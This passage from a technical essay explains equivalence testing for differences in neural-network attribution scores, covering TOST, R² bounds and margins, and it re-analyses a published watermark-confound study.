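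They also tested a counterfactual method that uses an image generator to make a small, realistic change that reverses the network's decision. If the change makes the watermark bolder and leaves the mouth alone, the network probably relies on the watermark. In place of a human expert, a network trained on unbiased data identified the changed pictures whose true class had stayed the same. Adding these pictures to the training data with their original labels and retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the balanced watermark test from 51.3% to 79.6%, which suggests that the changes had targeted the real cue. Wilming and colleagues showed that counterfactuals can also involve suppressors, so a changed mark still needs to be checked against the labels.

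Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, replace pixels with larger building blocks. Their method, DictXAI, has a dictionary of small patterns such as pen strokes. It writes each image as a weighted sum of a few of these patterns plus a remainder, so that the sum equals the image exactly:

image = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + remainder.

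It then applies LRP or another attribution method to the patterns instead of the pixels. This could make a watermark one or two entries in the dictionary, separate from the digit it overlaps.

To test this, they added a mark to every handwritten "6" in the training data: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying places or a small signature. They trained five networks, ranked the dictionary patterns by how much of their attribution fell on the mark, removed the highest-ranked patterns from the images and trained new networks. On test data with the mark spread evenly over all digits, the best new networks scored within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean images. This required removing 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns with DictXAI. Pixel-based LRP worked best after removing 5.7% to 9.6% of the pixels, and it left visible traces of the mark.

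This is good evidence that a dictionary can remove a known mark from an image without damaging the rest, but it doesn't show that DictXAI can discover a mark, because Schnake and colleagues gave every method a mask showing where the mark was. They also found the best number of patterns to remove by measuring accuracy on the balanced test data, which a user would already need to have. Every mark in the training data was a perfect cue for "6", so the experiment doesn't show whether the dictionary scores can distinguish a learned stripe from a useless one. Putting the same stripe on an equal share of the images of each digit would test this.

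## Tests that can show an attribution difference is negligible

In the watermark study, networks that had learned the mark as a cue gave it about as much attribution as networks trained with it as noise. Similar averages don't prove that the attribution score is useless for telling the networks apart. The true difference may be larger than the observed one, or the observed one may be large enough to be useful. An ordinary significance test can't show that a difference is negligible, because that requires deciding how large a difference would matter and then showing that the true difference is smaller.

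### Why a p-value is not enough

A significance test assumes that the true difference is exactly zero. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a difference at least as large as the observed one. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

A large p-value may only mean that there were few data. If two training settings differ by one standard deviation, measured between training runs, an experiment with five runs per setting would get p below 0.05 only about 29% of the time. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini (2022), in *Logistic Regression Equivalence*, point out that treating a large p-value as evidence of no difference creates a bad incentive. They study whether a computerised test for learning disabilities needs separate models for men and women. A developer who would rather not build two models has the best chance of finding "no difference" with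 a small sample and imprecise measurements.

A small p-value may accompany a trivial difference. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, give the example of a reading app that raises test scores by 0.30 standard deviations in a trial with 100 pupils per group, and by 0.03 in a trial with 10,000 per group. Both trials give p = 0.034. If a gain below 0.2 would not justify the cost, the second trial shows that the app isn't worth buying, while the first leaves the question open.

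Attribution studies can easily find differences that are statistically significant but very small, because they can score thousands of photographs. If we treat 1,440 photographs per setting as independent, a difference that explains only 0.13% of the variation in the scores is significant. Clark and colleagues report p below 10⁻¹⁶ for the difference between confounded and balanced networks, although the training setting explained at most 3% of the variation. A difference of exactly zero is also hardly plausible for networks that learned from different data.

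### Standardised difference and R²

The standardised difference d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If two settings have average RIW scores of 1.90 and 1.70 and a standard deviation of 0.40, then d = 0.20/0.40 = 0.5.

R² expresses the same difference as a share of the total variation. Measured in standard deviations, the averages of two equal groups each lie d/2 from the overall average. The variance between the groups is therefore d²/4 and the variance within them is 1, which gives

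R² = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + 1) = d² / (d² + 4).

A d of 0.5 corresponds to an R² of 5.9%, and an R² of 3% corresponds to a d of about 0.35.

Both measures depend on which scores we include. Suppose we add the same photographs without the watermark, and they score 0.8 lower in both settings. The difference between the settings is still 0.20, but the variance within each setting doubles from 0.16 to 0.32. R² therefore falls from 5.9% to 3.0%, so it is best to report the raw difference as well.

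### Mixed models and their R²

Attribution scores vary between photographs and between networks as well as between settings. A linear mixed model estimates these contributions together:

score = overall average + setting + photograph + training run + remainder.

The setting is a fixed effect because the researchers chose the settings and want to know the difference between them. Photographs and training runs are random effects because they are only a sample of those the researchers could have used. The model therefore treats their contributions as random draws from bell curves and estimates the variance of each curve.

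The following invented numbers match the example above, and the rest of the section uses them too.

| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Setting (averages 0.20 apart) | 0.01 |
| Photograph | 0.10 |
| Training run | 0.02 |
| Remainder | 0.04 |

The variances add up to 0.17. R² is 0.01/0.17 = 5.9% if it counts only the fixed effect, and 0.13/0.17 = 76% if it also counts the random effects. The higher figure mostly reflects the random effects, not the setting. Clark and colleagues print their models as "RIW ~ setting" and "RIW ~ WM", without listing any random effects. The edge filter's scores are the same in every setting but vary between photographs, and its R² for the setting is 0%, so the published values evidently count only the fixed effect.

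Averaging also changes R². If we average each network's scores over many photographs, the photograph and remainder terms almost disappear from the comparison between networks, and the setting explains 0.01/(0.01 + 0.02) = 33% of the variation. A claim that the setting explains "only 3%" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know whether each score is for a single photograph or is a network's average over many.

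### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as a margin M in either direction, so researchers need evidence that the difference is smaller than M.

The standard version uses two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level. One tests whether we can reject a true difference of M (the margin) or more, and the other whether we can reject a true difference of −M or less. If we can reject both, we conclude that the true difference is between −M and M.

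Suppose the observed difference is 0.05, its standard error is 0.06 and the margin is 0.20. The observed difference lies 2.5 standard errors below 0.20 and 4.2 standard errors above −0.20. The larger of the two one-sided p-values is 0.006, so the test supports a negligible difference.

A confidence interval gives the same answer. In a large sample, the first test rejects if the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors is below M. The second rejects if the observed difference minus 1.645 standard errors is above −M. Together, these conditions mean that the interval

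observed difference ± 1.645 × standard error

lies entirely inside the margin. This is a 90% interval, because it leaves out 5% on each side. In the example, it runs from −0.05 to 0.15. The chance of wrongly declaring a difference negligible is still at most 5%, not 10%, because the true difference can't be above M and below −M at the same time.

Researchers can run an ordinary test on the same data, with four possible outcomes:

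| 90% interval inside the margin | Ordinary test significant | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Any difference is negligible |
| Yes | Yes | There is a difference, but it is negligible |
| No | Yes | There is a difference, and it may matter |
| No | No | The data are inconclusive |

In the reading example, the 90% interval for the app's effect is 0.07 to 0.53 in the small trial and 0.01 to 0.05 in the large one. With a margin of 0.2, the effect in the small trial may matter, while the effect in the large trial is real but negligible.

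The informativeness explanation predicts higher attribution in the confounded setting, so a researcher testing only for a difference in that direction needs just the upper end of the interval to be below M.

### Testing whether R² is below a bound

If the margin is a share of the variation, researchers can test R² directly. Campbell and Lakens (2019), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, start from the usual F statistic for a regression with N observations and K explanatory variables:

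F = (R²/K) / ((1 − R²)/(N − K − 1)).

An ordinary test compares F with the values expected when the true R² is zero. Their test uses the values expected when the true R² equals a bound B. These follow a noncentral F distribution, whose noncentrality parameter is

N × B / (1 − B).

The p-value is the probability that this distribution gives an F no larger than the observed one. A small p-value is evidence that the true R² is below B. When Campbell and Lakens simulated data with a true R² equal to B, the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in 5% of cases, which is the intended rate.

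They apply the new test to a trial of the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they are being observed. The trial compared three groups of students, 4,580 in total, some of whom knew that a survey was about alcohol. Group membership explained 0.0216% of the variation in how much their drinking changed. An ordinary test gave p = 0.61, which is inconclusive. With a bound of 1% of the variation, the new test gave p ≈ 0.000000001, strong evidence that any effect was negligible by that standard.

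For two settings, K is 1. With 2,880 independent scores and a bound of 3%, the observed R² would have to be below about 2.1% to show that the difference is negligible. With only ten scores, one average from each of ten networks, it would have to be below 0.07%. An R² that low would occur only about 6% of the time even if the settings did not differ, because R² is biased upwards in small samples. With ten scores and no true difference, it averages 11%.

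The test assumes independent observations, and Campbell and Lakens warn against using it when the same subjects appear in every condition. It therefore doesn't suit image-level scores from the watermark study, where every network scored the same photographs. *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression* (Campbell, 2020) offers related tests for individual variables in a regression. Standardised effects are useful when the measurement scale is somewhat arbitrary, as it is for attribution scores.

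### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis combines the data with a prior, which describes what values were plausible beforehand, to give a probability for each possible size of the difference. The margin defines a region of practical equivalence, which *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (Shim, 2025) describes as the range of effects that are practically equivalent to each other. Researchers report how much of the probability lies inside this region.

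In the example with an observed difference of 0.05, a standard error of 0.06 and a margin of 0.20, a prior that favours no value gives a 99.4% probability that the difference is negligible. This probability is easier to interpret than a p-value, but it depends on the prior.

Bayesian researchers also use Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Patra and Jha note that a Bayes factor favouring a difference of exactly zero doesn't by itself show that the difference is below the margin.

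### Choosing a margin

None of these methods determines the margin. Researchers should set it before they see the data, since otherwise they could pick one just wide enough to contain the interval.

Suppose an auditor has two networks, one trained on confounded data and one on balanced data, and guesses that the one with the higher score was trained on the confounded data. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the guess is right with probability Φ(d/√2), as in the ideal-observer calculation.

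| Correct guesses | d | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.8% |
| 60% | 0.36 | 3.1% |
| 75% | 0.95 | 18.5% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 45% |

An R² of 3% corresponds to about 60% correct guesses, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the auditor needs at least 75% correct, any d below 0.95 is negligible for that purpose.

Whether a difference is negligible also depends on how the auditor uses the score, since a difference that is useless in a single map may be useful over a whole test set. With the variances in the example and a difference of 0.20, the auditor guesses correctly 64% of the time when scoring a different random photograph for each network. Scoring the same photograph for both raises this to 72% by removing the differences between photographs. Averaging over thousands of photographs raises it to 84%, and the remaining errors come from differences between training runs.

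**From a reference effect.** Researchers can also measure an effect that the score should detect and set the margin at a fraction of it. For example, if adding the watermark to a photograph raises RIW by 0.8, they might decide in advance that a difference between settings of less than a tenth of this, or 0.08, is negligible. They could also plant a cue that the network must use to predict the labels, as Zhou and colleagues did with their random labels, and compare its attribution with that of an equally visible useless mark.

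A reference effect also helps rule out the possibility that a test found no difference because it was too insensitive. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested whether eight language models could report that someone had altered their internal activations. None did better than chance. To check that the test could detect success, Ferrara trained a version of one model to report such changes. That version answered correctly in all 100 trials with a change and all 100 without one. A simple classifier that read the activations also detected the changes well above chance, so the activations contained the relevant information.

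The AUROC scores serve a similar purpose in the watermark study. Without them, equal attribution could mean that the confounded and balanced networks relied on the mark equally. Two sets of networks can have equivalent attribution but very different performance. Ashiri-Prossner and Benjamini likewise treat a model's coefficients, individual predictions and overall performance as separate questions, each with its own margin.

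**From the data.** Instead of choosing a margin, Ferrara reports the tightest one that the data support:

tightest margin = size of the observed difference + 1.645 × standard error.

In the running example, this is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.06 ≈ 0.15. In Ferrara's main analysis, the models' reports had an AUROC of about 0.5007, and the data ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level. Readers can compare such a bound with whatever margin they consider reasonable.

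A tight margin accounts only for random error. Ferrara dropped pairs of trials in which a model's answer was unreadable. Counting those answers as "no change reported" would have changed d′, another measure of the models' performance, from 0.004 to −0.122. For attribution maps, the choice of baseline or the use of absolute values could matter just as much. Ferrara's main analysis covered 11,216 pairs of trials but only two of the eight models, so its narrow bound applies to those two rather than to language models in general.

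### Photographs cannot replace training runs

Attribution studies face the same problem. Each network has one training setting, which is the same for every photograph. Scoring more photographs makes the average for that network more precise, but it doesn't show how another network trained on the same data would have turned out.

With the variances in the example, using five runs per setting and 1,440 photographs gives a standard error of 0.089 for the difference between two settings. Almost all of this error comes from variation between runs, so scoring a million photographs would not noticeably reduce it.

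If we average each photograph's score over the five networks and treat the 1,440 paired differences as the data, the standard error appears to be 0.0033, which is about 27 times too small. Even if the settings did not differ at all, chance differences between the runs would make the result significant in about 94% of experiments. If the true difference were exactly at the margin, an equivalence test would wrongly find it negligible about 48% of the time instead of 5%.

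Clark and colleagues fitted their mixed models to scores averaged in this way, so the models cannot separate an effect of the setting from a chance difference between runs.

The simplest remedy is to calculate one average score per network and compare the averages. If s is the standard deviation between runs in the same setting, the standard error for five runs per setting is s × √(2/5) = 0.63s. The standard deviation comes from only ten networks, so the multiplier for a 90% interval is 1.86 (the t value for 8 degrees of freedom) instead of 1.645. The interval is therefore

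observed difference ± 1.18s.

| Runs per setting | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | ± 1.74s |
| 5 | ± 1.18s |
| 10 | ± 0.78s |
| 20 | ± 0.53s |

If every run scores every photograph, researchers who want to keep the individual scores can use a mixed model with crossed random effects for photographs and runs. The model should also let the effect of the setting vary between photographs, since a mark over a dog's ear may have a different effect from one over the sky. The result should be close to that of the simple method, but the software must base its degrees of freedom on the number of runs. If it uses the thousands of photographs instead, the interval shrinks from ± 1.18s to ± 1.04s.

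Using the same photographs in every setting still helps, because the photographs' own contributions cancel. It helps most with questions about the mark itself, because each network scores both versions of a photograph, so the two scores can be compared within the same network.

When 25 networks come from five data splits and five random starts, the networks in each split share their training photographs, so they are not 25 independent runs. A cautious analysis averages the difference between settings over the random starts within each split and treats the five averages as the data. The 90% interval is then their mean ± 0.95 times their standard deviation.

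### When a margin is too small to test

Hait (2026), in *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?*, studies when a margin is too small for any analysis to tell negligible differences from important ones. This depends on the ratio of the margin to the standard error.

A 90% interval extends at least 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed difference, so it can't fit inside a smaller margin, even if that difference is exactly zero.

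Hait's main result applies to every possible method. Suppose we want to distinguish differences below (1 − ε)M from differences above (1 + ε)M. For a normally distributed estimate with a known standard error, the two worst-case error rates must add up to at least

2 × (1 − Φ(ε × M / standard error)).

A test that always gives the same answer has two error rates that add up to 1. With ε = 0.5, the test has to separate differences below half the margin from those above one and a half times the margin. For any method, the sum of the error rates is then at least 0.62 if the margin equals one standard error, and at least 0.05 if it equals four. A better test or a Bayesian analysis can't lower these limits, because the data don't contain the necessary information.

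With five runs per setting, s = 0.14 and a margin of 0.20, the ratio is about 2.2. Even if the settings did not differ at all, the two one-sided tests would show this only about a third of the time. The number of runs per setting needed for an 80% chance is roughly

17 × (s/M)²,

plus one or two when the number is small. This gives about 10 runs for a margin of 0.20 and 35 for a margin of 0.10.

Researchers should choose the number of training runs in advance. If they keep training networks until the interval fits within the range counted as negligible, the 5% error rate no longer holds. Patra and Jha simulated the same practice with ordinary significance tests. When they checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p below 0.05, 37.6% of studies with no true effect gave a false positive.

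### Several attribution methods

Researchers testing five attribution methods may need to correct for multiple testing, depending on what they claim. They need no correction to claim that the difference is negligible for all five, provided every method passes at the 5% level. If even one difference exceeds the margin, the claim is false, but that method would pass its test at most 5% of the time, so the chance of making the false claim is also at most 5%.

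Identifying which of the five methods have a negligible difference requires a correction for multiple tests. If all five true differences were at the margin and the tests were independent, the chance of wrongly declaring at least one negligible would be up to 23%. The Bonferroni correction tests each method at 1% instead of 5%, which widens the interval for five runs from ± 1.18s to ± 1.83s. This correction is stricter than necessary when methods give nearly the same scores, as Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP do with a zero baseline.

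### What to report

A study that calls an attribution difference negligible should report:

- the margin, the reason for it, and whether the researchers fixed it before seeing the data;
- the raw difference with its 90% interval, calculated from training runs;
- the number of runs, data splits and photographs, and the standard deviation between runs;
- for any R², which scores it covers and whether it counts random effects;
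- evidence that the networks differ in how much they rely on the feature;
- a reference effect that the score does detect;
- the number of attribution methods tested and any correction;
- how the result changes under other reasonable ways of scoring the maps.

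## Re-analysing the published watermark results

The claim that confounded and balanced training have almost the same effect on the attribution maps rests largely on one number, an R² of at most 3%. Clark and colleagues also published the means and standard errors behind it, so we can recalculate it. The low value depends on which photographs are included.

### The published analysis

For each training setting, Clark and colleagues analysed 1,440 averaged scores for test photographs with the fixed-position mark and 1,440 for the same photographs without it. For each attribution method, they fitted one model with the presence of the mark as the explanatory factor and another with the training setting. The table gives the percentage of RIW variation that each factor explains.

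| Factor | Settings included | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark present or not | All three | 45 | 64 | 63 | 67 | 54 |
| Mark present or not | Confounded, balanced | 61 | 70 | 68 | 70 | 67 |
| Mark present or not | Confounded, no-watermark | 54 | 70 | 69 | 72 | 63 |
| Mark present or not | Balanced, no-watermark | 42 | 62 | 62 | 65 | 50 |
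| Training setting | All three | 31 | 11 | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Training setting | Confounded, balanced | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Training setting | Confounded, no-watermark | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Training setting | Balanced, no-watermark | 33 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 17 |

The watermark explains 39% of the variation for the edge filter and 51% for the raw image, and the training setting explains none. For the five attribution methods, every difference between training settings has p < 10⁻¹⁶.

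Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods have almost no ability to tell an informative watermark from an uninformative one, based on an R² of 2% to 3% for confounded against balanced training. They report no equivalence test or margin, so calling the difference marginal is a judgement about the size of R². The comparisons with the no-watermark setting show that training can matter a good deal, with R² values of up to 33%.

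### Which model produced these numbers

Clark and colleagues fitted their mixed models with Matlab's fitlme function, but their printed formulas contain no random effects. According to MathWorks' reference page *LinearMixedModel*, random effects go in brackets, so one for photographs would look something like "(1 | photograph)". A formula without brackets specifies an ordinary regression with only fixed effects. The printed formulas may be abbreviated.

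The public code does not settle this. The README by Clark and colleagues lists Python scripts for making the images, training the networks and scoring the maps, but none for the mixed models.

The R² values provide better evidence. A calculation with fixed effects only gives nearly the same values as the published ones. If the model had included a term for each photograph, the published R² for the mark should be higher, because MathWorks calculates R² from predictions that include the random effects. The difference would be most obvious with the edge filter, whose scores for a photograph are identical in every setting.

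### Rebuilding R² from the means

The following calculations are new and do not come from the paper. The published table of means has a separate entry for each training setting, for cats and dogs, and for photographs with and without the mark. Each entry covers 720 photographs, so we can recover the standard deviation:

standard deviation = standard error × √720 ≈ standard error × 26.8.

For Integrated Gradients on marked cats, the standard error is 0.009 in both the confounded and balanced settings, which gives a standard deviation of 0.24. Combining the means and standard deviations of all the entries gives the total variance and the part due to each factor. This is the result for Integrated Gradients, comparing confounded with balanced training on both animals:

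| Source of variation | Marked and unmarked photographs | Marked photographs only |
|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 0.0036 | 0.0068 |
| Presence of the mark | 0.1190 | none |
| Everything else | 0.0452 | 0.0540 |
| Total | 0.1678 | 0.0608 |
| Share due to training setting | 2.1% | 11.2% |

The left column reproduces the published 2%. The same calculation gives 1.6% for Deconvolution, 2.1% for Gradient SHAP, 3.1% for LRP-ε and 2.8% for LRP-αβ, which all match the published values after rounding. For the presence of the mark, it gives 61%, 71%, 68%, 70% and 68% for the five methods in the order of the first table, within one point of the published values. For the edge filter, it gives 38%, compared with the published 39%. So the published R² values come from a regression on the pooled scores that does not account for differences between photographs.

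As in the earlier invented example, adding the unmarked photographs lowers the share by increasing the total variance, here to almost three times its value for marked photographs alone. Adding them also roughly halves the variance due to training, because the unmarked photographs differ less between the two settings.

The pooled R² correctly measures how much of all the variation in the experiment comes from the training setting. But Clark and colleagues chose to take exactly half of the scores from marked photographs, and a different mix would have given a different R². Someone who sees a highlighted watermark and wonders whether the network learned it as a cue is looking at a marked photograph, so the variation between marked and unmarked photographs is irrelevant to that question.

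Shares of variance often depend on the study design in this way. In *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, Lakens (2013) compares two sets of ratings whose means differ by one point. Partial eta squared, a measure of explained variance, is 0.26 if the ratings come from different people and 0.71 if the same people gave both sets, because the paired analysis leaves the differences between people out of the denominator.

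### Confounded against balanced on marked photographs

The next table gives the standardised difference d between the two settings. The last column gives R² for marked photographs of both animals together.

| Method | d, marked cats | d, marked dogs | Published R² | R² on marked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2% | 9% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2% | 11% |
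| Gradient SHAP | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3% | 15% |
| LRP-αβ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3% | 19% |

These values are approximate because the published means have only two decimals and the standard errors have three. For Integrated Gradients on cats, d could be from 0.63 to 0.79.

By convention, a d of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and recommends explaining what an effect means in practice. One way to do this is with the common language effect size, which equals the auditor's chance of a correct guess in the earlier example. For Integrated Gradients, a marked cat photograph in the confounded setting scores higher than one in the balanced setting about 69% of the time. For LRP-αβ, the figure is 75% for cats and 77% for dogs. These differences are useful evidence, but far from enough to conclude that a particular network relies on a shortcut.

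Deconvolution is unusual because it separates the confounded networks from the balanced ones mainly on dog photographs. On cats, the mark scores 1.38 in the confounded networks and 1.36 in the balanced ones, so an auditor who used only cat photographs would see almost no difference between the settings. On dogs, the scores are 1.36 and 1.21, a larger standardised difference than with any other method. The mark is associated with dogs in the confounded data, so the confounded networks may have learned something that shows up mainly on dogs. With five networks per setting, the pattern could also be chance.

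Part of the difference between settings remains even when the mark is absent. For Integrated Gradients on cats, about half of it does. If we compare how much the mark adds to each photograph's score, the difference between settings falls from 0.17 to 0.09, and d falls to about 0.3. For LRP-αβ, the difference only falls from 0.34 to 0.31, and d stays at about 0.9. Of the five methods, the evidence of a response to a learned cue when the mark appears is therefore strongest for LRP-αβ. Clark and colleagues also noticed in their histograms that LRP-αβ was an exception.

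### A worked equivalence test

Is a difference of 0.17 small enough to ignore? For marked cats and Integrated Gradients, both means have a standard error of 0.009. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.009² + 0.009²) = 0.0127,

and the 90% interval is

0.17 ± 1.645 × 0.0127, or 0.15 to 0.19.

If differences below 0.10 are treated as negligible, the equivalence test fails. The whole interval lies above 0.10, which is evidence that the difference is not negligible. The test passes if the margin is instead set at half the mark's own effect. Adding the mark raises the balanced networks' RIW by 0.69, so this margin is about 0.35, and the whole interval lies within it.

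The table repeats the calculation for the other methods on marked cats.

| Method | Difference | 90% interval | Half the mark's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.17 | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.34 |
| LRP-ε | 0.21 | 0.19 to 0.23 | 0.34 |
| LRP-αβ | 0.34 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.40 |

All five methods pass with the wide margin, but only Deconvolution passes with a margin of 0.10. On dogs, Deconvolution fails with both margins, because its difference is 0.15 and the wide margin, half the mark's own effect, is only 0.10. The result for LRP-αβ on dogs is inconclusive even with the wide margin, because its interval, 0.29 to 0.35, includes the margin of about 0.33.

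The result also depends on the choice of score. If we test how much the mark adds to the score, rather than the score on marked photographs itself, the interval for Integrated Gradients on cats is 0.07 to 0.11, which is inconclusive because it includes the margin of 0.10.

We chose both margins after seeing the data, so these tests illustrate the method and can't establish whether the difference is negligible. When neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect reliably. With 720 photographs per setting and 80% power, that would be a d of about 0.15, or 0.04 on the RIW scale, and the difference of 0.17 is far larger, so it would fail the test. But the margin depends on which sample size we use, and if we count the five networks per setting instead of the photographs, it is about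 two standard deviations between networks.

### Which conclusions survive

A high score on the watermark in one network's maps still cannot show that the network learned it as a cue. Networks trained without watermarks produce the highest scores, and this is clearer when the unmarked photographs are left out. For Integrated Gradients, leaving them out raises the share of variation explained by confounded versus no-watermark training from 7% to 45%, with the no-watermark networks scoring higher. An auditor who compared one marked cat photograph from each of these two settings and attributed the higher score to a shortcut would be wrong about 90% of the time.

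The large effect of the mark itself also remains after re-analysis. For Integrated Gradients on cats, this effect is about four times the difference between confounded and balanced training. The reversal with inverted colours, the main evidence that several methods follow stored pixel values, doesn't depend on R².

The re-analysis weakens the claim that the maps contain almost no trace of whether the mark was a cue or noise in training, because training explains 9% to 19% of the variation in these averaged scores on marked photographs. It also weakens the broader statement by Clark and colleagues that attributions are largely independent of the model. Salience can dominate the maps while training still has a visible effect on them.

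An auditor could use that effect only by comparing a network's score with those of otherwise similar networks trained with the mark as noise. A score of 1.89 means little unless the auditor knows that those networks average 1.72. Most people with one trained network don't have such a comparison, and anyone who can train balanced networks can also measure reliance directly.

### What the averages hide

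The re-analysis has the same basic weakness as the original, because both use scores that Clark and colleagues had already averaged over five networks.

Averaging makes the scores less noisy than those of a single network, so d is probably too large for an auditor who has only one network. If the five networks' scores for the same photograph vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging reduces this part of the variance from 0.040 to 0.008. Restoring the lost variance would raise the overall standard deviation for marked cats from 0.24 to 0.30 and reduce d from 0.70 to 0.57. The 0.2 is invented and can't be checked from the published averages.

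The calculation also treats the scores in the two settings as independent, although they come from the same photographs. A photograph that scores high in one setting probably scores high in the other. If the correlation r between settings were 0.5, the standard error of the difference would fall from 0.0127 to 0.009. Lakens calculates a paired effect size by dividing d by √(2(1 − r)). With r = 0.8, d would rise from 0.70 to 1.1, and about 87% of photographs would score higher in the confounded setting than in the balanced one. The published table gives no correlations between settings.

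The most serious problem is variation between training runs. The original p-values assume that the 5,760 averaged scores are independent, but they come from only ten networks. The interval of 0.15 to 0.19 likewise applies only to these networks on other photographs. If s is the standard deviation between the networks' average scores, the interval for new networks from the same split is 0.17 ± 1.18s. Its upper end is below 0.35 only if s is less than 0.15, and its lower end is above 0.10 only if s is less than 0.06. If s is more than 0.14, the interval includes zero, and we could not be confident that confounded training raises the score at all.

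The results of all five methods agree in direction, but they come from the same ten networks, so they are not five independent confirmations. The experiment with a variable watermark position used newly trained networks and gave similar histograms, which is somewhat reassuring, but Clark and colleagues did not publish its means.

### The data that would settle it

The published results lack the individual RIW scores for each photograph and network before averaging. Clark and colleagues trained 25 networks per setting and offer their results files on request. According to their README, the scoring script takes the data split and the network's random seed as inputs, so anyone with the trained networks can compute each network's scores separately. The scripts allow for ten splits and ten seeds, more than the paper used.

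With these individual scores, anyone could run the cautious analysis described earlier, which uses one average difference per data split. They could also measure how much a photograph's score varies between networks and how strongly the settings are correlated, information the estimates of d above lack.

A new study could fix its margin in advance. In an example from Lakens, researchers repeating a psychology experiment set the margin at the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. With five networks per setting, this rule gives a margin of about 1.1 times the standard deviation between networks, and showing that a difference is smaller than that would take about 15 networks per setting. This margin is probably too generous, because with a difference that large, an auditor who averaged each network's scores over many photographs could pick out the confounded network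 78% of the time. Halving the margin would take about 60 networks per setting, which is feasible for networks this small.
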